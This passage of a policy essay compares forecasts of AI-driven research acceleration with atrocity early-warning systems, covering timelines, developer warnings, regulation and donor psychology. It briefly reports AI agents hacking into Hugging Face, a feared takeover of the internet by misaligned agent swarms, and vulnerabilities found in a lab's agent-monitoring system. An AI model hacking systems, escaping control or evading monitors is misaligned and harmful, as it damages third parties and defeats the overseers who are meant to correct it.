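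Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is the best current sceptical reply, and Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings a few weeks earlier. Tadepalli doubts that computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, and if that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

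Tadepalli also finds the staff's answers implausible, because if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies people work only about 1.3 times faster, which would raise the overall pace by 10% to 12%.

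OpenAI's survey understates the total effect of AI because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI may have gained less from AI than Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up was larger than 1.3, but 1.3 is far below 12. An informal poll of people estimating their own productivity is weak evidence for the higher number, and Tadepalli is probably right that extra experimental compute explains part of the acceleration.

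### Forecasts that differ by twenty years

The AI Futures Project drew the boldest conclusion from METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

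Their methods produced different dates. Extrapolating staff reports of faster work gave mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of research that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. They also ran their main model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which was how they read METR's result. The median date in those futures was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May.

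*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The survey asked experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone is if anything easier than outperforming top experts, so the definitions do not explain the gap. The panel answered before METR's report came out, which may explain part of the gap, but one report about one company seems unlikely to account for twenty years.

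Some of these disagreements are only about timing, including how far METR's tasks differ from real research, whether experimental compute grew faster than usual at Anthropic, and how much AI helps Anthropic's staff. Someone sceptical on all these points could still expect an intelligence explosion in the 2030s.

Other disagreements are about whether it can happen at all:

- Fully automated research might not keep speeding up if the supply of computing power is fixed. Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that Anthropic's progress counts against the most extreme version of this view, in which extra research labour barely helps. But a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some better algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs. Davidson thinks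 the evidence makes an explosion more likely, but writes that it "could still go either way".
- AI that is superhuman at AI research might not become superhuman at everything else. Doing so may require data from other fields that take a long time to collect. Tadepalli notes that METR's report is no evidence either way, because it covers only AI research.

The panel gave dates, but it seems likely that many of its members doubted that an explosion would happen. An expert who expects one soon after AI research is automated would hardly answer 2050 unless they also expected the automation to take decades.

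Forecasters of AI acceleration have only a short record, and it contains large errors in both directions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many measurable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on these had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In August 2026 the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more that November. Three months later the group concluded from METR's report that AI was doing so. The group deserves credit for publishing predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, but a model that has just given such low odds to what happened is a poor basis for a confident new date.

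### When a warning justifies action

A simple rule for acting under uncertainty compares the expected benefit with the cost. Act if

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, s the share of that loss the action would prevent, and C its cost.

Suppose a mass killing in India would cost 10,000 lives, and value each life at $10 million, roughly what American regulators use for safety rules at home. The loss is then $100 billion. If preventive action would save one life in ten, a 7.5% risk makes it worth up to $750 million:

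0.075 × $100 billion × 0.1 = $750 million

A $10 million programme of diplomacy and local mediation easily passes. A $1 billion peacekeeping force fails because it would need a risk of at least 10%. It would pass if the risk were 13%, the figure obtained by scaling up the project's estimates to the historical average.

The record of past mass killings makes p usable in this calculation. It shows that the estimates may be too low by a factor of nearly two, and knowing this is enough to separate measures that clearly pass from those that are too close to call. The record does not provide s, and the model can't be used to estimate it because the model is not causal. Whether diplomacy would save one life in ten or one in a thousand is largely a guess, even for atrocities.

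For AI, p itself is in dispute. Suppose a long pause in training the most advanced models would cost $500 billion. Suppose also that an intelligence explosion would on average cause losses of $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world economic output, after allowing for the chance that it goes well. If the pause would prevent a tenth of those losses, it is worthwhile when the chance of an explosion in the period concerned is above 5%.

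Someone who uses a probability of 50%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for AI that outperforms top experts before 2028, gets an expected benefit of $5 trillion, ten times the $500 billion cost. A sceptic might give a 10% chance that AI research is fully automated by then and a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion follows. That makes the combined probability 2% and the expected benefit $200 billion, less than half the cost. The two people reach opposite conclusions from the same rule, and there are no past intelligence explosions to show which of them is better calibrated.

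Averaging the two estimates doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the weights. Equal weights give 26% and a clear case for the pause. Forecasters of mass killings can give more weight to whichever model has predicted better, but an event without precedent provides no record for comparing models. Including human extinction in L doesn't help much either, because almost any probability then justifies almost any measure, including contradictory ones. A pause could even make s negative, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

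Most of this dispute doesn't matter for cheap measures. A $100 million monitoring programme that prevented one-thousandth of the loss would be worth $2 billion at the sceptic's 2%. Governments can therefore pay people to watch for an intelligence explosion without first settling when it would happen, but they need better evidence before imposing measures that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

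### Atrocity forecasts are also vague about time and place

This comparison might seem to overrate atrocity forecasting. The Early Warning Project's ranking covers whole countries and two-year periods. It can identify India but not a state or city within it, and it appears when much of the period is over. A third of new mass killings happen in countries outside the top 30. The ranking also gives a foreign ministry little idea of when to act if a country is always on the list. Sudan has been near the top for years, and The Independent reported that it came first in an earlier edition with a risk of 7%.

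Sudan ranked second in the project's 2024–25 risk assessment, but the model is not designed to forecast the escalation of an existing mass killing. The massacre in El Fasher in October 2025 was such an escalation, because the project had already classed the RSF's attacks in Darfur as a mass killing that began in 2023. Only the Yale lab's satellite work identified the city as being at risk, and even its analysts thought an assault was imminent almost two years before it happened.

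Shorter-term forecasts have trouble too. VIEWS, an Uppsala project that forecasts deaths from political violence, tends to underestimate them, according to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute. In late 2025, its projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month. The increase was a useful warning, but it also shows that the earlier figure was of little use to anyone planning a year ahead.

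The objection is right that atrocity forecasters often can't say when or where a mass killing will start, and on timing alone they may be no better than AI forecasters. But they know roughly how often they are wrong. One or two new mass killings have started each year since 1960, so forecasters have something like a hundred cases to learn from, and they can test their current model against the next few years. An AI forecaster can be just as careful and still not know whether a stated 50% should be 5%.

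The record could also mislead atrocity forecasters if the causes of mass killing changed, and a hundred cases are few for assessing more than 30 variables. But forecasters would eventually discover their errors, because new cases keep occurring. The first intelligence explosion might be the only one, and by the time it showed whether the forecasts about AI were right, it would be too late to use the result.

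### Risk rankings, indicators and false alarms

Risk rankings do not work for AI as they do for atrocities. Atrocity rankings work because there are many countries to compare and enough past killings to show which differences matter. Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI, and none has set off an intelligence explosion. Someone could usefully rank them by how much of their research they have automated, but nobody could check whether the top company was nine times as dangerous as one lower down, or more dangerous at all.

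Lists of indicators can carry over to AI if people choose the indicators differently. The Early Warning Project can start with a long list of variables and use past cases to find which ones predict killing. With no past cases, a long list of AI indicators will produce many alarming graphs and no way to weigh them. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) also argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a steeper line on a graph may not mean faster progress. METR's time horizon is an example. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that, for AI, going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

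The most useful indicators are those on which rival theories make different predictions. One is growth in experimental compute at each leading company, which would show whether Cotra or Tadepalli better explains Anthropic's speed-up. Another is whether progress keeps accelerating while computing power grows at a steady rate, since Davidson's question about the feedback loop depends on it. A third is whether gains in AI research spread to work that computers can't easily check. None of these would give a reliable probability of an explosion, but each could reduce the disagreement between sceptics and believers.

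Atrocity prevention has good reason to tolerate false alarms. If 27 or more of 30 high-risk countries have no new mass killing, modest preventive work in all 30 can still be worth the money, and officials can know this in advance. The same argument supports inexpensive precautions against AI acceleration, such as monitoring and emergency planning. It does not justify an expensive pause, because nobody knows whether a warning about AI acceleration is right one time in two or one time in fifty. Forecasters who name a year and then revise it also lose some of the trust they will need later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a few months, and that Eli Lifland's forecast had shifted by a similar amount. Revising a forecast is sensible when the evidence changes, but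 officials who have to act on it would do better to plan for a range of dates.

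## Private developers as the source of both the hazard and the evidence

Most of the evidence behind forecasts of AI acceleration comes from the companies whose work the forecasts describe. People planning atrocities, by contrast, usually hide their plans. Yale's analysts could still infer the RSF's plan for El Fasher remotely, because preparations for mass killing leave visible traces, such as vehicles, fires and people on the move.

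AI developers cause the acceleration, hold the best evidence of it and issue many of the warnings about it. For the situation in Sudan to be comparable, a militia would have to publish monthly figures on its own preparations for atrocities and ask the Security Council to restrain it. Satellite images can't show outsiders how much of a company's research AI carries out. They know that the share at Anthropic reached 26% in August 2026 because Anthropic published it.

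### Six months of warnings from the companies

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development. According to Scientific American, the company planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

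On 28 July, over 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), its central request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted these tools to be available if needed, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI backed the letter as a company, saying in a statement that it expected the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

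On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow down now. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and in July OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is unusually specific for an AI warning, with a mechanism, a scale and a time frame of March to September 2027.

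His second essay, on 30 November, turned the call into an outline for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government or licensed third parties test models, and can block both releases and internal training.
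- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks.
- Developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Developers may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have kept up.

Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the fourth part. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

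A 60-day wait could slow an intelligence explosion much earlier than a 14-day wait. In the model of Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. If every doubling needs one new model and research stops during the wait, a 60-day wait would last as long as the fourth doubling, halving the pace at that point and reducing it further afterwards. A 14-day wait would not have the same effect until about the ninth doubling, when the software would already be some 250 times better. Either wait would have a smaller effect in practice, because research can continue with older models. A 14-day wait would therefore do little to limit the speed of an intelligence explosion, although Amodei calls it an experiment and may lengthen it.

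### Sincerity, advertising and rivalry

A developer may warn about its product out of sincere concern. The warning may also be advertising, because calling a product dangerously powerful implies that it is powerful, or an attempt to hinder rivals, who would also have to slow down. A developer can have all three motives at once, and readers can't tell from the wording how much each one mattered.

Sceptics have been making this point since June. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". The blogger Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, noted that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic, which would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors stood still. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the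 race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still thought him the wrong person to set the pace.

Yale's lab had nothing to sell, so it faced a different problem from AI developers. British officials asked it to be more certain but, in Raymond's account, never accused it of wanting a massacre for its own benefit. Better satellite images can resolve doubts about accuracy, but not about motive.

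A developer that warns of a hazard can partly answer doubts about its motives by giving something up. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026) on 10 June, proposed a demanding test in which the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. The frontier would then stop moving, and no company would get far ahead of the others. Howard, who does not want to slow AI down, complained that Anthropic had done the opposite by reserving its best model for frontier research.

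By that test, Anthropic's November measures are a sacrifice, though a small one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models and was moving over 100 more technical staff into safety and security, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. A company interested only in publicity could have given up less.

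### The charge of regulatory capture

In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the alarm about AI as a political ploy. He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the new push for regulation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When Amodei published his plan in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Heavy regulation may protect large companies because they can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't.

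Sacks had also asked why AI companies need Washington's permission to slow down, and Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, thought the question exposed a bluff. A reasonable answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. Amodei had already acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Since then Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own, so the question has lost some of its force.

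The details of the November plan also count against the charge. A start-up would bear none of the costs until it approached the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed that law. A company looking for protection would normally ask for a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate" but strongly agrees with Amodei on both the federal minimum and liability.

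Part of the charge still holds. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside it and a waiting period of sorts, so a law requiring them would burden it less than its rivals. A limit on capabilities might also stop a challenger just as it was catching up. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that the companies don't need to capture regulations they created themselves. This objection would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere, and the remedy is for legislators to have someone else draft the thresholds.

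METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, and what Amodei hopes to gain from that estimate does not affect whether it is correct. But Washington has not separated the question of whether AI is accelerating from the question of what AI executives hope to gain. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the September warnings met political intransigence, and in October *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

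### Two labs, each with a private alarm

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats this suspicion as a problem in game theory. Each of two competing labs has an early warning system whose results only that lab can see. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

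The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. In physics, hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a lab's own systems might cause a disaster that would cost it 100, and that a safety project would remove the danger at a cost of 10. If the lab carries out the project while its rival races ahead, it also loses 40 in market position. With p as the probability of disaster, it acts alone only if

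p × 100 > 10 + 40

which requires p to be above 50%. If both labs acted together, neither would lose its position and 10% would be enough. A warning that puts the danger at 30% easily justifies joint action, but each lab sits and waits for the other.

Disclosing the evidence looks like the way out, and the paper's second result is that it can fail. A lab that selects its evidence to make a warning look more severe undermines trust in everything it shares. The reason is easy to see with Bayes' rule. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance of real danger. An honest lab would send an alarming report 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After receiving one, the rival should put the danger at

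0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

Now suppose the lab runs many tests and passes on only the most frightening results. It might then send an alarming report 60% of the time even when there is no danger. The same report should now raise the rival's estimate of the probability of danger only from 20% to 25%. Even if every result in the report is genuine, the rival discounts it because it can't see the results the lab left out.

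According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. The events of September fit this fairly well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, as Parekh recounts, while Washington dismissed it as a hoax. Unlike politicians, frontier companies can look for the same acceleration in their own research. But the events fit Sacks's theory just as well, since the companies that agreed stood to gain if Sacks is right. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, dissented.

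Developers also disclose the AI evidence selectively. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about its speed-up. Amodei has conceded that in Anthropic's safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as support for the argument that a long report is not necessarily complete.

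A developer may gain by exaggerating the danger of AI in general, but it also gains by playing down the danger of the models it currently sells. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers had seen non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A government therefore can't correct for a developer's motives by assuming that every claim overstates the danger, and it needs someone to examine the evidence.

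### How warnings change behaviour

Warnings can also alter the danger itself. In atrocity prevention, the best-known argument of this kind is political scientist Alan Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008). Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Kuperman argued that the prospect of foreign rescue works like insurance for vulnerable groups, so their leaders start or prolong rebellions they would otherwise avoid, and the state retaliates against civilians. His main cases were Bosnia and Kosovo, where he interviewed leaders who had counted on outside help.

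Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012) that armed conflicts and mass atrocities had not become more common as the idea of a responsibility to protect civilians spread. Foreign governments also intervene so seldom that a rebel leader would be foolish to rely on them. Bellamy and Williams seem right about the general pattern, though Kuperman may well be right about Kosovo. But his argument concerns promises to intervene, so it applies to a warning only if the warning makes intervention look more likely. Few people who watched El Fasher would conclude that it does. The clearest apparent side effect there was beneficial, since the RSF seems to have paused after the Security Council resolution of June 2024.

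Unlike atrocity warnings, AI warnings have no threatened group to embolden, but a warning that AI may soon be immensely powerful gives investors and rival companies a reason to hurry. The most striking evidence is a February 2023 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning of catastrophe from AI, had done more than anyone to accelerate its development. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but he was in a position to know how his own company began.

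*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how a "warning shot", a real but limited disaster, would affect a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. If each company believes it is more likely than its rival to handle the technology safely, evidence of greater danger makes it more anxious to win, and the race speeds up. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough that governments change the incentives, for example by making developers liable. The same logic could apply to states.

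In the first real test, OpenAI did slow down, at least for a while. It paused its own training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported, and Altman began to talk about pacing development. Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for slowing down either. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced its delay and its 14-day wait, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is very weak evidence.

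Over decades, warnings about AI probably helped create the companies they are now about. Nobody has shown that the warnings of 2026 sped up AI development, and this would be difficult to show because large sums were already being invested. The sensible precaution is to avoid telling a company or government that its rival is about to win, since that warning is the most likely to make it speed up.

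### Facebook in Myanmar

The closest precedent for warning a technology company about mass harm is Facebook in Myanmar. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that at least 6,700 died violently in the first month. Many people in Myanmar used the internet almost entirely through Facebook, where hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading for years.

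Steve Stecklow's Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), traces warnings to Facebook back to November 2013, when the documentary maker Aela Callan met one of its vice-presidents. In 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at the company's headquarters that Facebook risked playing the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Early that year, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

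These warnings were early and clear, came from people who lived or worked in Myanmar, and reached reasonably senior people at Facebook. But Facebook faced no consequence for ignoring them. Myanmar was a small market, no law required the company to act, and the people in danger had no power over it. Expense doesn't explain the delay, since Burmese-speaking reviewers would have cost Facebook a trivial amount.

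Facebook acted once others could embarrass it. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg credited the company's systems with catching messages inciting violence in Myanmar. Six local organisations replied in an open letter that they, not Facebook's systems, had found the messages and reported them. On 27 August a UN mission called for Myanmar's top generals to be prosecuted for genocide, and Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief the same day. By the end of the year it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. Facebook admitted that it had been too slow. Nobody knows how many lives earlier action would have saved, since the army did the killing and had its own reasons for it.

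The Facebook precedent shows that a company can receive accurate warnings for four years and still neglect even inexpensive precautions. But once a company decides to act, it can do so in a day, without needing a Security Council vote that a member could veto. Facebook's managers needed outsiders to tell them what Burmese posts meant, whereas an AI developer's managers understand the danger better than their critics do. A campaign that aims mainly to raise awareness inside AI companies would therefore be wasting its time.

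### What a government can do to a company

Britain could not send inspectors into the RSF's camps or fine it for failing to report its plans. A government can use diplomacy, sanctions, prosecution and force against a perpetrator abroad, but it needs other states' help for most of these. A company, however, is subject to the law of the country where it operates, so that country's government can make it disclose its records, let in auditors or withdraw a product.

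American states have begun by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

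These laws suit accidents better than acceleration. An incident is an event such as the theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or a system escaping control and hurting someone. A doubling in the pace of research is neither, so a company could go through the early stages of an intelligence explosion without an incident to report. The Illinois audits may also start too late, if the forecasters who expect fully automated research in 2027 are right. Requiring companies to report regularly what share of their research AI carries out would be an easy improvement, and Anthropic already publishes this figure voluntarily.

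Outside testing is still largely voluntary, and companies can refuse it or delay it until it is useless. In August 2025 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company had given the AI Security Institute access only after releasing the model, and the institute had no power to require it sooner. Amodei's proposal to let testers block training as well as release would fix this, and it is the part of his plan that would burden Anthropic most.

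The US government showed in June 2026 that it can already force a developer to withdraw AI models with one order from its trade ministry, whereas no government has ever halted a massacre abroad that way. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains how this amounts to licensing without a licensing law.

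The new approach was fast, but executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called it worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to Politico reporting cited in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Their complaint is self-interested but fair, because a company can't prepare for rules that nobody has written down. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it for research, which is where acceleration happens.

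Officials can also use this power for purposes unrelated to safety. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A company that has seen this may hesitate to give officials evidence that its models are dangerous. Published criteria and a right of appeal would protect companies and help keep them willing to share such warnings.

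### Monitors, insiders and shame

Independent monitoring is even more necessary for AI than for atrocities, because the alternative is to take the developer's word. It is also harder to keep independent. Yale's lab could still get satellite images after it gave up American money, but an evaluator that falls out with Anthropic loses all access to the evidence. METR has so far managed to be critical from inside. It reported in October that one of its employees, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic and OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily and could stop doing so. The law should give evaluators a right of entry, and someone other than the developer should decide what they may publish.

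Channels for insiders to report concerns are also worth building, though the July letter is weaker evidence for them than its 1,200 signatures suggest. The signatories accused nobody and asked the government for something OpenAI publicly supported. An employee who reports that a company is hiding a particular result takes a much greater risk. Sacks's treatment of Coxon's resignation suggests how such a person could be treated in public, so a confidential route to a regulator with the power to check the claim would be more useful than protection for speaking to the press.

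Shaming should work better on AI companies than on most perpetrators of atrocities, because the companies depend on a small number of researchers who can easily leave. The RSF does not have the same worry about recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then almost always took more interest in that practice.

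It is hard to choose what to shame developers for. Revealing that a company's technology is dangerous has little effect when its chief executive has already published two essays about the danger. A better target is a gap between what a company recommends and what it does, especially one that anyone can measure, such as the gap between 60 days and 14 days.

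## Moving people to act when there are no victims yet

An official who believes a warning still needs a motive to act on it. Campaigners against atrocities try to provide one by showing the victims, for example through a photograph of a child or a survivor's testimony. People who warn of an intelligence explosion have no victims to show. This may be less of a handicap than it looks, because the evidence that visible victims move people to act is weaker than most campaigners assume.

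### Identifiable victims and psychic numbing

In 1987 a toddler, Jessica McClure, fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent over $700,000 to help her. Psychologists attribute such responses to the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to people known only as a number.

The best-known experiments comparing how people respond to a single victim and to statistics are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In the first, the researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some participants read statistics about hunger in four African countries. Others saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that their money would go to her. Participants gave an average of $2.83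 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

The averages above exclude the half of each group who had first read a short explanation of the effect. Those participants gave almost equally to the two appeals, but only because they gave less to Rokia ($1.36). In another experiment, with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average donation from $2.38 to $1.43. Thinking about the numbers seemed to reduce people's sympathy for Rokia without making them feel any for the millions described in the statistics.

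An earlier experiment comes closer to the situation of people who warn about AI. In Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), participants who had kept their money could share it with others who had lost theirs. They knew the losers only by a number, but they gave more when chance had already settled who the losers were than when it was about to. The researchers also asked people to donate toward a house for a needy family. People gave more if the charity "has selected" the family than if it "will select" one, though they didn't learn which family it was in either case. If these results are right, a warning about AI acceleration moves people less merely because it is not yet settled whom the acceleration would harm.

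Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay first published in 2007, used this research to explain why governments and the public have so often ignored genocide. Slovic argues that people act on feelings, and that their feelings do not keep pace with the number of dead. The essay offers two models of how this happens. In the first, each further death adds less feeling than the one before, much as a second lamp brightens a room less than the first. Psychologists describe such responses with a power law:

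felt size = (actual size)^β, where β is less than 1

In some studies of brightness, β is about 0.5. If the same value applied to deaths, 60,000 would feel only about three times as bad as 6,000, and the gap between the two estimates for El Fasher would make little difference to how the public reacted.

In the second, bleaker model, feeling is strongest for a single victim, starts to decline at two and eventually collapses, which Slovic calls psychic numbing. In one experiment, Swedish students gave less to Rokia and a boy named Moussa together than other students gave to either child alone. Slovic concluded that the world cannot rely on compassion to stop genocide and needs laws and institutions that compel governments to respond.

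### How well the experiments have held up

In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results on the identifiable victim effect and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help. If half of all participants donate, a correlation of 0.05 means that 52.5% of those who see an identified victim donate, compared with 47.5% of those who don't. The effect appeared mainly in appeals for a single victim, such as a photographed child living in poverty. In the largest studies the correlation was close to zero, including 0.004 in one with 12,802 participants.

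When small studies find an effect and large ones don't, a likely reason is that journals published the small studies that found one and researchers shelved the rest. Maier, Wong and Feldman corrected for this in 2023 and got a correlation of 0.002, which in the same example would mean 50.1% against 49.9%. They also repeated the Rokia experiments with about 1,000 Americans. Identifying the victim had accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations in the first original experiment, but it accounted for none in the replication, where the margin of error allowed for at most 0.3%. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and records the outcome as "failed".

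One weakness of the replication is that it asked about imaginary money, whereas the original participants had five real dollar bills. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) also used imaginary donations, in five studies with 7,996 participants. Identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more, and in one study they offered less. Perhaps feelings affect giving more when the money is real, but an effect that depends so heavily on the set-up is a poor basis for a political campaign.

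Few of these experiments apply directly to government. *The elusive power of the individual victim* is more relevant than most because it measured support for policies as well as donations. It found no difference between appeals that showed one victim and appeals that showed many. The evidence that sympathy fades as the number of victims grows is somewhat stronger. *Helping one or helping many?*, which combined 95 samples totaling 13,259 people, reported that larger groups of victims attract less help, but researchers who repeated a classic experiment on this numbing effect with 4,799 people got mixed results.

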